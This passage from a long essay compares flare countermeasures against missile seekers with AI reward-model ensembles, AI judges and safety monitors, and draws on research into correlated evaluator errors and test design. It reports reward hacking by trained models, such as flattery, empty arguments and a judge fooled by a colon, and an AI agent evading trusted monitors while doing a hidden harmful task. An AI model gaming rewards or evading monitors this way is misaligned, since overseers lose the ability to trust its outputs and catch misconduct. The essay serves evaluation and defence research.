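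The selected answer may also be worse than the best candidate available. Afrin and Shihab show that this loss of quality averages at most twice the limit on overstatement. They also simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and search size, with up to 32 candidates and normally distributed errors. The average overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12 percent of its limit.

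The formula depends heavily on the assumption about tails. Suppose an ensemble scores every answer correctly except one in 100,000, which contains an exploit and scores 20 points too high. The error's variance is only 0.004, and using that as $v$ would limit the overstatement to 0.33 points for a million candidates. But a million candidates contain about ten exploits on average, so the winner's score is almost certain to be 20 points too high. The formula holds for this ensemble only if $v$ is about 17, more than 4,000 times the variance. A developer who had checked a few thousand ordinary answers would probably not have seen the exploit.

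Afrin and Shihab also devised a limit that assumes nothing about the tails except that scores fall within a fixed range. When they tried it on school maths problems with 80 pairs of answers, it was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

The limit still holds if each new candidate depends on earlier scores, as long as the ensemble's error on that candidate averages zero given the search history. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition, because a model that has learned to raise its scores through flattery will tend to produce answers that score too high. Afrin and Shihab therefore do not extend their guarantee to training in which the model keeps changing in response to the evaluators.

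### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared mistake

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method can detect shared errors from the evaluators' scores alone. This includes methods that trust answers on which the evaluators agree.

Take any quantity $h$ that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Suppose that an answer's true quality is $q+h$ instead of $q$, and that every evaluator's error is $e_j-h$ instead of $e_j$. Every score stays the same, because

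$$(q+h)+(e_j-h)=q+e_j.$$

The differences between evaluators stay the same too, but the ensemble's error has changed by $h$. Any calculation based only on the scores gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot detect this change.

Suppose five evaluators all give answer A a score of 8 and answer B a score of 4. The answers may really be worth 8 and 4, or A may be worth 3 and B worth 9, with all five evaluators overrating A and underrating B by five points. In both cases the evaluators agree perfectly and best-of-K selection picks A.

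Disagreement among evaluators gives information about their private errors, which averaging already reduces. If the errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, disagreement is independent of the error that remains in the average. Choosing the output with the highest average score also selects mainly for shared error. With five such evaluators and $\rho = 0.6$, shared error makes up 88 percent of the expected overstatement in the chosen output's score, compared with 60 percent for a single evaluator.

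Finding a shared error therefore requires an outside check, such as a proof checker or careful human judgement. Many researchers use another AI model instead, but that model's mistakes can look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. If it underrates an answer, for example, every evaluator in the ensemble appears to overrate it.

Two checks with unrelated mistakes can solve this. For each answer, the researcher measures one evaluator's error against the first check and another's against the second, then multiplies the two errors. When these products are averaged over many answers, the checks' mistakes cancel, leaving the true covariance of the evaluators' errors. This worked in Afrin and Shihab's simulations, but real checks worked less well. When two models from different families served as the checks, their rankings of answers to maths problems had a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended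 prompts the correlation was −0.21, so at least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality.

### Two early experiments with different conclusions

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five reward models. Most of the reward models had 44 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the scores treated as true. The five members of an ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

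The experiments compared three rules for combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the models' scores. In best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 candidates, all three beat the typical single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. Averaging alone led to overoptimization in this setting when the labels were noisy, while the other two rules showed none.

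In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the quality of the result.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then made five reward models from each, so they could compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but two reward models from different pretrained models picked different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

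The more varied ensembles did better. In one best-of-K test on summaries, a larger reward model compared each selected summary with the unoptimized model's. It preferred the selected summary 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model did the selecting, 87.3 percent when an ensemble built on one pretrained model did, and 90 percent when an ensemble built on five did.

Reinforcement learning still found exploits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, about half its answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the aim was factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

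The studies' designs explain much of why their conclusions differ. Coste and colleagues used the gold model both to label the training data and to judge the results. If that model overrated lists, an experiment of this kind would count lists as good answers and could not expose the mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and read the outputs for odd habits. They also judged some results with a second model that had not seen the preference data, and it revealed more reward hacking than the judge trained on that data.

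The label noise probably mattered too. When Coste and colleagues trained with noisy labels under the averaging rule, the variance between ensemble members rose about 2.5 times during reinforcement learning, so the optimizer was finding answers on which the members disagreed. Cautious rules work well against such answers, but the lists and long summaries were exploits on which the members agreed.

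### A rising ensemble reward and falling accuracy

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school maths problems without telling it the answers. An evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes". Qwen3-4B-Base was both the model being trained and the evaluator, and its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent.

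With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and call it "the only logical conclusion", which the evaluator tended to reward.

To make the reward harder to exploit, Rentschler and Roberts added three frozen models from other developers and averaged the four log probabilities. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed again. The model being trained had found empty arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

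This is stronger evidence against averaging than it might seem, because an average of logarithms already gives a lot of weight to a single low probability. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 99 percent and the fourth assigns it 1 percent, the ordinary average is 75 percent, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to only 31 percent. The model could therefore gain a great deal by raising the fourth evaluator's probability. However, all four evaluators were small and one was the model in training, so a stronger ensemble might have lasted longer.

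Rentschler and Roberts got much better results in another experiment, where they went back to a single evaluator but showed it the correct answers to some of the problems as an outside check. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had answers to 10 percent of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1 percent.

### Mistakes that model families share

An obvious way to reduce $\rho$ is to use models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options, random guesses would match a third of the time. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs matched 60 percent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared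 with 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Such mistakes cannot explain all of it, since almost every pair agreed more often than chance would predict.

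Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges. A judge that shares a mistake with another model marks that model's wrong answer as correct. Each judge therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same kind of favouritism with a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. If two models agree on a fraction $c_{\text{obs}}$ of questions, and independent models with the same accuracies would agree on $c_{\text{exp}}$, their similarity is

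$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones, and gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

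Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. If that trend has continued, combining today's best models may remove fewer errors than these studies suggest.

The effective size of a whole panel comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as

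$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18.$$

Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94 percent of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer would need correct answers to identify that member.

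When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

Using judges from different companies did not help much. The most correlated pair in the panel was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel with one judge from each model family had an effective size of only 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation. Many of the items were ambiguous, so the majority view was not always clearly right, but the effective size was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

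Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5. They treated another model's scores as the truth, which may have made the shared error look larger than it was. With 32 candidate answers, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overestimate of the selected answer's quality by 33 percent for one generating model and 46 percent for another. The gap in quality between the selected answer and the best candidate shrank by only 10 and 16 percent, respectively.

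The correlation between reward models also changes during optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning against one reward model lowered its agreement with the others. A reward model that is not used in training can therefore be a better check than its ordinary correlation with the training reward model suggests. It will lose some of that advantage if the developer adds its score to the reward.

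### Averages, lowest scores, vetoes and disagreement penalties

Each rule for combining scores stops a different kind of decoy. In the invented example below, five evaluators score five answers. The last column shows each answer's average score minus half the variance of its scores.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Average | Median | Lowest | With variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
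| Ordinary | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Fools one evaluator | 2 | 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.6 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Fools three evaluators | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 | 5.6 | 8 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Fools all evaluators | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Good, but one evaluator dislikes it | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 7 | 1 | 2.9 |

The average ranks the answer that fools one evaluator above the ordinary one, because one very high score can outweigh four low ones. The median works when one or two evaluators are fooled but fails once three are. The lowest score and the variance penalty reject every decoy except the one that fools all five evaluators, but they also rank the good answer in the last row below the ordinary one.

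The variance penalty works here because the errors are lopsided. A large mistake by one evaluator raises both the average and the variance. If the errors were normally distributed, the variance would be independent of the error in the average, and the penalty would only add noise to the choice.

A veto works like applying a pass mark to the lowest score, because an answer must satisfy every evaluator. Suppose each of five evaluators wrongly passes 10 percent of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad answer in 100,000 passes all five, and a search through 1,000 bad answers has about a 1 percent chance of finding one that does. If 1 percent of bad answers fool all five for the same reason, the same search is almost certain to succeed.

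This strictness also means rejecting more good answers. If each of the five evaluators wrongly rejects 5 percent of good answers, a veto by any of them rejects up to 25 percent, or 23 percent if their mistakes are independent. Shared mistakes bring that figure closer to 5 percent, so with correlated evaluators a veto rejects fewer good answers but is also less useful.

Taking the lowest score penalizes some good answers more than others. If the evaluators' private errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low. This wouldn't matter if every answer lost the same amount. But if the standard deviation is 0.5 for familiar kinds of answers and 1.5 for unusual ones, an unusual answer has to be about 1.2 points better than a familiar one to get the same score on average.

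*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two types of reward hacking that occur when preference data contain few examples of some kinds of answer. In Type I, poor answers look good, and in Type II, good answers look poor. Under the usual model of human preferences, a judge picks the worse of two answers 27 percent of the time when their qualities differ by one unit. So if the data contain only one comparison for a rare kind of answer, its estimated quality depends partly on chance. Cautious scoring guards against Type I errors but can make Type II errors more common.

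None of the experiments directly measured how many good answers each rule rejected. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score generally worked worse than using the average, using the median or penalizing disagreement, although cautious rules did slightly better than the average for small reward models on one task. Coste and colleagues found the cautious rules clearly better when labels were noisy. Both results make sense if caution helps mainly when individual reward models make large mistakes that the others don't share.

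Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on 120 maths problems. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each, and five reward models chose one. Forty-four of the problems had at least one correct solution.

| Rule | Problems with a correct solution chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, which models shared influences on the scores | 11 |
| Average | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Average with a disagreement penalty | 13 |
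| Average weighted by measured covariance | 13 |

The average and the best rules differed by one problem, far too small a difference to rank them. All the rules missed most of the problems that had a correct solution. Across all possible panels, using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points.

Kohli also tried to weight the judges better, with similar results. Even with weights derived from the correct answers, the methods that behaved consistently closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

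A different approach combines the models themselves, so only one has to run for each answer. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model with several parallel components, then merged them into one by averaging their parameters. They compared it with ensembles of four reward models during reinforcement learning. The better merged versions generally earned higher scores from a larger gold model than ensembles that used the average, the lowest score or a variance penalty. But the merged model's gold score also fell after its peak, and Fu and Xue caution that merging does not guarantee protection against exploits. A merged model also produces no separate scores to compare, so a developer can't use disagreement between them as a warning.

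### Which rule resembles a two-band seeker

A two-band seeker compares its two signals, which none of these rules does. A flare's brightness raises both signals at once, and neither an average nor a veto removes this common-mode error.

The disagreement penalty is the closest of these methods to a two-band seeker, because it uses the differences between evaluators, but it uses them in the opposite way. An ensemble with this penalty takes what its members' scores have in common as a measure of quality and their differences as a sign of error, whereas a two-band seeker ignores what the bands have in common and classifies a source by the ratio between them.

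This does not contradict Afrin and Shihab's proof, which allows for extra assumptions about how the scores arise. Planck's law and the known temperature of engines provide those assumptions for the seeker. Reward models that all estimate overall quality have no comparable law connecting their scores. In place of such a law, CARE assumes a particular statistical structure for the shared errors, but it did no better than the plain average on the 120 maths problems.

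A closer equivalent would use evaluators that measure different things and check whether their results are related as they are in honest work. For example, programs that a reward model rates highly should usually pass hidden tests. A high rating with failed tests would be suspicious, just as too much short-wavelength radiation from a supposed aircraft is. Rejecting every program that fails the hidden tests would also catch this case. Comparing results is more useful when neither measurement is conclusive alone, as with the two infrared bands. The relation would also need to be hard to fake, since chemists defeated the two-band test by making flares that emitted the two bands in the right ratio.

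## Seekers tuned to familiar flares, and monitors tested on known attacks

According to one American officer, Soviet flares beat an American seeker because they did not resemble the flares its designers had used, even though they lacked the careful matching that the two-band test required.

### Soviet flares and the AIM-9P

John Manclark commanded the US Air Force's 4477th Test and Evaluation Squadron from 1985 to 1987. The squadron secretly flew Soviet-built fighters in Nevada, mainly to train American pilots. Manclark's aim for those pilots was "to kill a MiG the first time they saw it," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Constant Peg*.

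In 2012 Manclark described a missile test to Bill Sweetman of Aviation Week, and The National Interest's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* (2017) quotes his account. The CIA had given the squadron a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 attack aircraft lost in Afghanistan. It arrived as a box with loose wires, and the squadron's mechanics had it working on a MiG-21 four hours later. In 1987 the testers tried it against the AIM-9P, a Sidewinder missile designed to reject flares. The missile ignored American flares and went straight for the target, but it chased the Soviet ones.

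Manclark explained that the designers had built the missile to reject American flares. Soviet flares differed in burn time, intensity and rate of separation from the aircraft. They were "dirty, and none of them looked the same". He added that the same thing had happened with other weapons, which he could not discuss because they were still in service.

This is one man's recollection after 25 years, and he gave no number of trials and no success rate. Corroboration may be hard to find. According to Conway's review of *Red Eagles*, Steve Davies's 2008 book about the squadron, Davies interviewed about 40 people, mostly pilots, but most of the mechanics refused or failed to appear. Still, Manclark was in a good position to know, and the story does not flatter his own side.

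Public sources do not reveal how the AIM-9P recognised flares. The differences Manclark listed concern timing, brightness and motion, so the seeker may have used a time-based trigger, such as a sudden rise in brightness, instead of comparing colours.

The Soviet flares could have worked better because they were irregular. Suppose every American flare brightens faster than a set rate, and a seeker rejects anything that does. If 30 percent of another country's flares brighten more slowly than that because its factories are less consistent, a salvo of six will include at least one slow flare 88 percent of the time, and one may be all the crew needs.

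More trials with American flares would not have exposed the problem. If a seeker rejects 100 flares in a row, we can be about 95 percent confident that it fails against fewer than 3 percent of flares from the same stock. That confidence does not extend to flares from a different factory.

### A missed shot over Syria

On 18 June 2017 Lieutenant Commander Michael Tremel, a US Navy pilot, fired an AIM-9X at a Syrian Su-22 that had just bombed American-backed forces near Raqqa. The AIM-9X is a much newer Sidewinder whose seeker forms an infrared image. Tremel's missile missed, and he shot the aircraft down with a radar-guided AIM-120.

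Within days, some commentators were treating this as a repeat of 1987. The National Interest reported as fact that the Su-22's flares had decoyed the missile, although it acknowledged the Pentagon had released no details. The Dupuy Institute's *Why did the AIM-9X Sidewinder Miss?* (2017) passed on a similar theory from Popular Mechanics but described it as speculation. One of the two accounts puts the range at about half a mile, the other at 1.5 miles.

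Tremel described the shot at a naval aviators' convention that September. "I lose the smoke trail and I have no idea what happened," he said, as Seck reported in *A Different Feeling* (2017). A year later, in Navy Times' *The inside story of how a US Navy pilot shot down* (2018), he said he had thought at the time that he might be too close, and that the missile had perhaps reached the jet before its fuse could work.

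The War Zone's *Here's The Definitive Account Of The Syrian Su-22 Shoot Down*, which summarises the convention panel, notes that none of the pilots mentioned Syrian flares. The only flares in their accounts are American ones, which Tremel released as a warning while flying close over the Syrian jet. The article suggests that the missile simply malfunctioned, and notes that American testers try the Sidewinder against many kinds of decoy.

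Flares, a short range or a malfunction could each explain the miss, and one miss is not enough to tell which is right. The cockpit recording might help, but the military told The War Zone that it was classified or could not be released. Without better evidence, the shot should not count as a second case of a seeker tuned to the wrong flares.

### Seventeen misses and one hit

Even a long run of consistent results can mislead if they all come from one type of missile. White gives an example from the early 1970s, when testers fired live Redeye missiles at a drone carrying an infrared jammer. The Redeye was an American shoulder-fired missile with a conical-scan seeker.

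An infrared jammer of that period was a hot source on the aircraft that flickered at about the rate of the missile's scan. A spin-scan seeker keeps its target in view all the time, so the flicker can make the target appear to lie in the wrong direction. A conical-scan seeker is immune in theory, because it is pointed elsewhere when the false signal would have to arrive. Engineers hoped a jammer could still disturb the missile's flight enough to cause a miss.

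The trial seemed to confirm this. Seventeen missiles missed the drone. The testers then turned the jammer off, and the eighteenth missile hit.

The 17 misses in a row were strong evidence that jammed Redeyes rarely hit. If they had hit 16 percent of the time, the chance of 17 straight misses would have been only about 5 percent. The single shot with the jammer off was weaker evidence that the jammer caused the misses. If the jammer had no effect and exactly one of the 18 missiles happened to hit, there was a one in 18 chance that it would be the unjammed one. The comparison is convincing only if an unjammed Redeye usually hit such a drone, which one shot could not establish.

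The larger problem was the choice of missile. The Redeye worked at a shorter wavelength than later missiles, and at that wavelength a jammer could more easily outshine the aircraft. The jammer also overloaded a stage of the electronics that only the Redeye had, which caused the wide misses. When testers tried jammers against later conical-scan missiles, fewer missed, and by smaller distances. More shots with the Redeye would have made the result more precise but no more relevant to those missiles.

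### Captive seekers, simulations and live missiles

White describes several ways to test a countermeasure, each of which leaves something out.

| Method | What it includes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Captive seeker in a van or under an aircraft | A real seeker, aircraft, background and countermeasure | The seeker does not fly towards the target |
| Simulation with real guidance hardware | A real guidance system and a modelled approach | The aircraft, flares and flight exist only as models |
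| Fully digital simulation | A modelled approach, repeated as often as needed | The missile's circuits are also a model |
| Live fire | A real missile in flight | High cost, so few shots |

Leaving out the approach matters because the scene changes quickly as a missile closes in, and a captive seeker measures something close to a single moment of that change. Seen from the side at 2 km, a flare 20 metres from an aircraft appears about 0.6 degrees away from it. At 200 metres, the same gap spans 5.7 degrees.

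Captive tests became less decisive as seekers improved. If a jammer quickly throws a seeker off its target, a captive test can show a clear success. Against a conical-scan missile, a jammer may only make the flight path wobble, and whether that causes a miss depends on the rest of the flight. Engineers therefore increasingly use captive seekers to check simulations. They record the seeker's signals at a fixed range and compare them with a simulation run at the same range.

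White prefers live fire whenever it is affordable, but the Redeye trial shows that someone still has to work out why each missile missed. Live tests can also be easier than combat. According to The National Interest, the Sparrow, a radar-guided American missile, destroyed its target in 80 to 90 percent of shots during development and in 50 to 60 percent during operational tests. Early in the Vietnam War, 27 of 340 shots hit, or 8 percent. Decoys explain little of that drop, since many missiles broke down or were fired outside their limits, but the tests did not include those conditions either.

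The Pentagon's Center for Countermeasures runs many American tests of this kind. It is independent of the programmes whose equipment it examines, and it tests both American and foreign weapons. DOT&E's *Center for Countermeasures* reports more than 50 test activities on over 40 systems in the 2013 financial year. In some of these tests, seekers from shoulder-fired missiles, set up as they would be after launch, reacted to flares from real aircraft.

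The Center's work in a test called Seeker Bowl XII, held in October and November 2016, is an example of how it operates. The US Army flew five types of aircraft against infrared seekers in a van, beginning with the flare sequences that crews already used. According to DOT&E, the Center's analysts processed the data almost immediately, so the Army could change the timing and pattern of the flares during the test. Based on the results, the Army changed the sequences on two helicopters, the CH-47F and the UH-60L.

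In such a test, the flare designers see how a seeker responds and then try again. This gives them feedback a crew in combat doesn't get. But they can do it only with seekers they possess, and the winning sequence may suit those seekers too closely. The AIM-9P's designers had the same problem when tuning their seeker against the flares they had.

### Fixed and adaptive tests of image classifiers

Machine learning researchers face a similar choice between testing with familiar attacks and letting the attacker adjust. Much of the early evidence came from adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. For example, altering a few pixels can make a classifier label a cat as a truck.

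A fixed test uses $n$ attacks chosen without reference to the defence. Its result is the share that succeed:

$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i),$$

where $s(x_i)$ is 1 if attack $x_i$ fools the defence and 0 otherwise. In an adaptive test, the attacker gets up to $B$ attempts at each of $n$ cases and can use the earlier results to choose the next attempt. If $x_{i,b}$ is attempt $b$ at case $i$, the result is

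$$A(B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{b\le B}s(x_{i,b}).$$

For a given attacker, the adaptive success rate $A(B)$ never falls as the number of allowed attempts $B$ grows, so a low rate means little unless the researchers report $B$. A high success rate in a fixed or adaptive test proves that the defence has a weakness, but a low rate in a fixed test is compatible with almost any rate in an adaptive one.

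In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, nearly all of them for image classifiers, and got past every one. The designers of these defences had tried to run adaptive attacks themselves, but their attacks were too weak or missed an important part of the defence.

One of the thirteen defences used a network whose output jumped abruptly as the image changed. Attackers usually follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. The jumps made the gradient nearly useless, so the standard attack failed and the classifier looked robust. Tramèr and colleagues used many slightly different copies of the image to estimate which way to change it. This smoothed out the jumps, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell almost to zero.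 They had to adapt the method to each defence and concluded that no single standard attack would be enough for all of them.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) had already tested whether several weak defences would be stronger together. They tried three combinations. One simplified images in two ways, by reducing their colours and by smoothing them. Another used classifiers that specialised in different groups of easily confused categories. The last combined three detectors that different researchers had designed separately. In all three cases, an attacker who knew about the whole combination defeated it with only small changes to the images.

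This result means that the earlier figure of one bad answer in 100,000 getting past five independent evaluators applies only to answers produced without regard to those evaluators. An attacker who can measure all five verdicts can start with a bad answer that passes two evaluators, change it until it passes a third, and continue until it passes all five.

Both studies are old and used small classifiers that nobody would deploy today. An attacker also has more freedom with pixels than with words, because a slight change to a word usually produces a different word. But evaluations can still fail the way the original ones did, because a weak attack and a strong defence both produce a low attack success rate.

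### Tests of reward models and AI judges

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answer pairs for which people have already chosen the better answer. Small changes to the set can greatly lower the model's scores.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) paired correct answers with answers that contained subtle mistakes, then varied the style of both. In the hardest condition, the correct answer was short and plain, and the wrong one was long and neatly formatted. The leading reward models picked the correct answer only 46.6 percent of the time on average, slightly below chance. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered existing test items in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them. The reward models' accuracy fell substantially, in some cases to well below chance.

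Reward models also score lower on new questions. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from new prompts, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, because most of the new items require the reward model to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. A model that judges about 90 percent of pairs correctly would pick the best of four about 73 percent of the time if its mistakes were independent ($0.9^3 = 0.729$). The format alone could therefore account for a drop of about 17 points, so the result is weaker evidence of overfitting to the old questions than the 20-point drop suggests.

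AI judges that compare an answer with a correct reference answer can fail even more simply. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which the model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings that promised a solution. The judge marked these as correct. The researchers then tried similar empty answers on other judges. Some large open models accepted certain openings more than half the time on some sets of problems. GPT-4o accepted a single colon as a correct answer in roughly a third of cases on the set where it did worst.

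Zhao and colleagues trained a new judge with 20,000 examples of such openings marked as wrong, and it almost never accepted the openings they had tested. The AIM-9P's rejection of American flares was a similar success. To find out whether the new judge has other weaknesses, someone would have to train a model against it and read that model's output.

None of these tests searched for the worst case, so their numbers probably understate what an optimizer could achieve. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) did search for it, using reinforcement learning to train a model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and others scored low. The trained model found poor answers that scored highly even with Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model. This method depends on disagreement between reward models, so it would miss exploits that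 work on all of them.

Training runs meant to improve a model can also serve as adaptive tests. In 2026, such runs exposed the flawed reward behind the legal reasoning model and the empty arguments that satisfied most of Rentschler and Roberts's panel of judges. A fixed test of those judges before training would not have included these arguments, because the model had not yet produced them.

Monitors have the same weakness. In *Adaptive Attacks on Trusted Monitors Subvert AI Control Protocols*, Terekhov, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent a hidden harmful task and knowledge of the monitor that would read its work. The agent consistently evaded a range of monitors. One safety procedure made the problem worse. When an action looked suspicious, the procedure drew several alternatives and kept the one with the lowest suspicion score. This best-of-K selection favored actions whose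 harm the monitor missed.

The pattern extends to safeguards on language models generally. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve recent defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

### What a fair test requires

In a fair test, the attacker can target the complete system. If a developer combines three monitors and sends borderline cases to a person, the attacker should face the monitors and the human review together and know the thresholds. Attacking each monitor separately could make the combination look stronger than it is, as it would have for the detectors that He and colleagues studied.

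The test also needs evidence that the attack works. The Redeye testers were right to fire a missile with the jammer off, even if one shot was too few. A researcher can run the attack on an undefended system, where it should succeed easily. They can also remove the limits on the attacker. An attacker allowed to replace a whole image can fool any classifier, for example by swapping a cat for a truck while the correct label stays "cat". If the measured success rate is still low without limits, the attack is broken and the test hasn't measured the defence.

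Some test attacks should come from sources the defence's designers have not used. Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded attacks on a monitor, 100 from each of ten types. If the developer trains on a random 800 and tests on the other 200, every type will almost certainly appear in both groups. The result then measures how well the monitor handles new examples of familiar types of attack, as trials with more American flares would have done for a missile seeker. It is better to train on eight types and test on the other two. This test is harder, and its result depends on which types are left out, so the developer should repeat it leaving out different ones.

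Testers have to judge whether an attack succeeded using something other than the system under test. If they use a reward model to check whether an attack on that same model produced a bad answer, they will miss the attacks that fooled it. Careful human reading or a proof checker can establish whether the answer was bad.

The test also needs to include honest behaviour, because a monitor that flags everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. Suppose one action in 10,000 is misconduct, and a monitor catches 95 percent of misconduct while flagging 1 percent of honest actions. Its reviewers will see about 105 false alarms for every real case it catches. Lowering the threshold for flagging an action might stop more attacks but produce more false alarms than a small team could review.

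Finally, somebody other than the designers should run the test, and should hold back part of it until the defence is final. The Center for Countermeasures provides independent testing for aircraft. Independence matters even when the designers are honest. The designers of the thirteen defences reported their own attacks openly, but they had spent much more effort on building the defences than on breaking them.

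### When the real opponent is weaker

A common objection is that such tests assume an attacker who hardly exists. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) makes this argument using phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector. The pages used simple tricks, such as blurred or cropped logos, instead of the mathematical attacks common in research. A company that prepares only for the perfect attacker may waste money, and it might also reject a monitor that would have stopped most real misconduct.

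The objection partly holds for monitors. An agent at work may never learn which of its actions the monitor flagged, much as an aircrew rarely learns how a seeker responded to a flare, so it would have to guess what the monitor looks for. A monitor that fails against an attacker with full knowledge of it can still catch a careless model. But an attacker's ignorance may protect a system less than its owners expect. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues at RAND, an attacker who guessed the classifier's design wrongly did nearly as much damage as one with full knowledge.

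The objection is much weaker for reward models. Reinforcement learning scores every attempt, so an adaptive test with a large budget closely resembles a reward model's normal use. The same applies to a monitor if developers reward a model for avoiding the monitor's flags, or repeatedly change the model until the flags disappear.

Weak opponents can also defeat a defence tested only on familiar attacks. Nothing in Manclark's account suggests that Soviet engineers had studied the AIM-9P or designed their flares to fool it. They made flares to their own standards, and the missile happened not to reject them. A new language model may similarly have habits of phrasing or reasoning that no earlier model had, and a monitor may misread them even if the model is not trying to hide anything.

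Developers can handle this uncertainty by testing against several attackers and reporting each result separately. One attacker might know nothing about the monitor, another might know its design but get no feedback, and a third might see its verdict on every attempt. If a monitor catches 95 percent of misconduct by the uninformed attacker, 70 percent by the one that knows the design and 10 percent by the one with feedback, it may be worth using on deployed agents. The same figures would be a strong reason not to use its verdicts as a training reward.

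## Imaging seekers, laser jammers and monitors that see more

Missile designers can also make a seeker harder to fool by giving it more to measure. They first changed how the seeker scans the sky, and later replaced its single detector with an array that forms an image. AI developers have similarly let monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions.

### How a thermal jammer deceives a spin-scan seeker

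White dates the first thermal jammers, flickering heat sources like the one in the Redeye trial, to the late 1960s. Flares run out quickly and work best when the crew knows a missile is coming. Engineers hoped to avoid both weaknesses with jammers, which can run for the whole flight.

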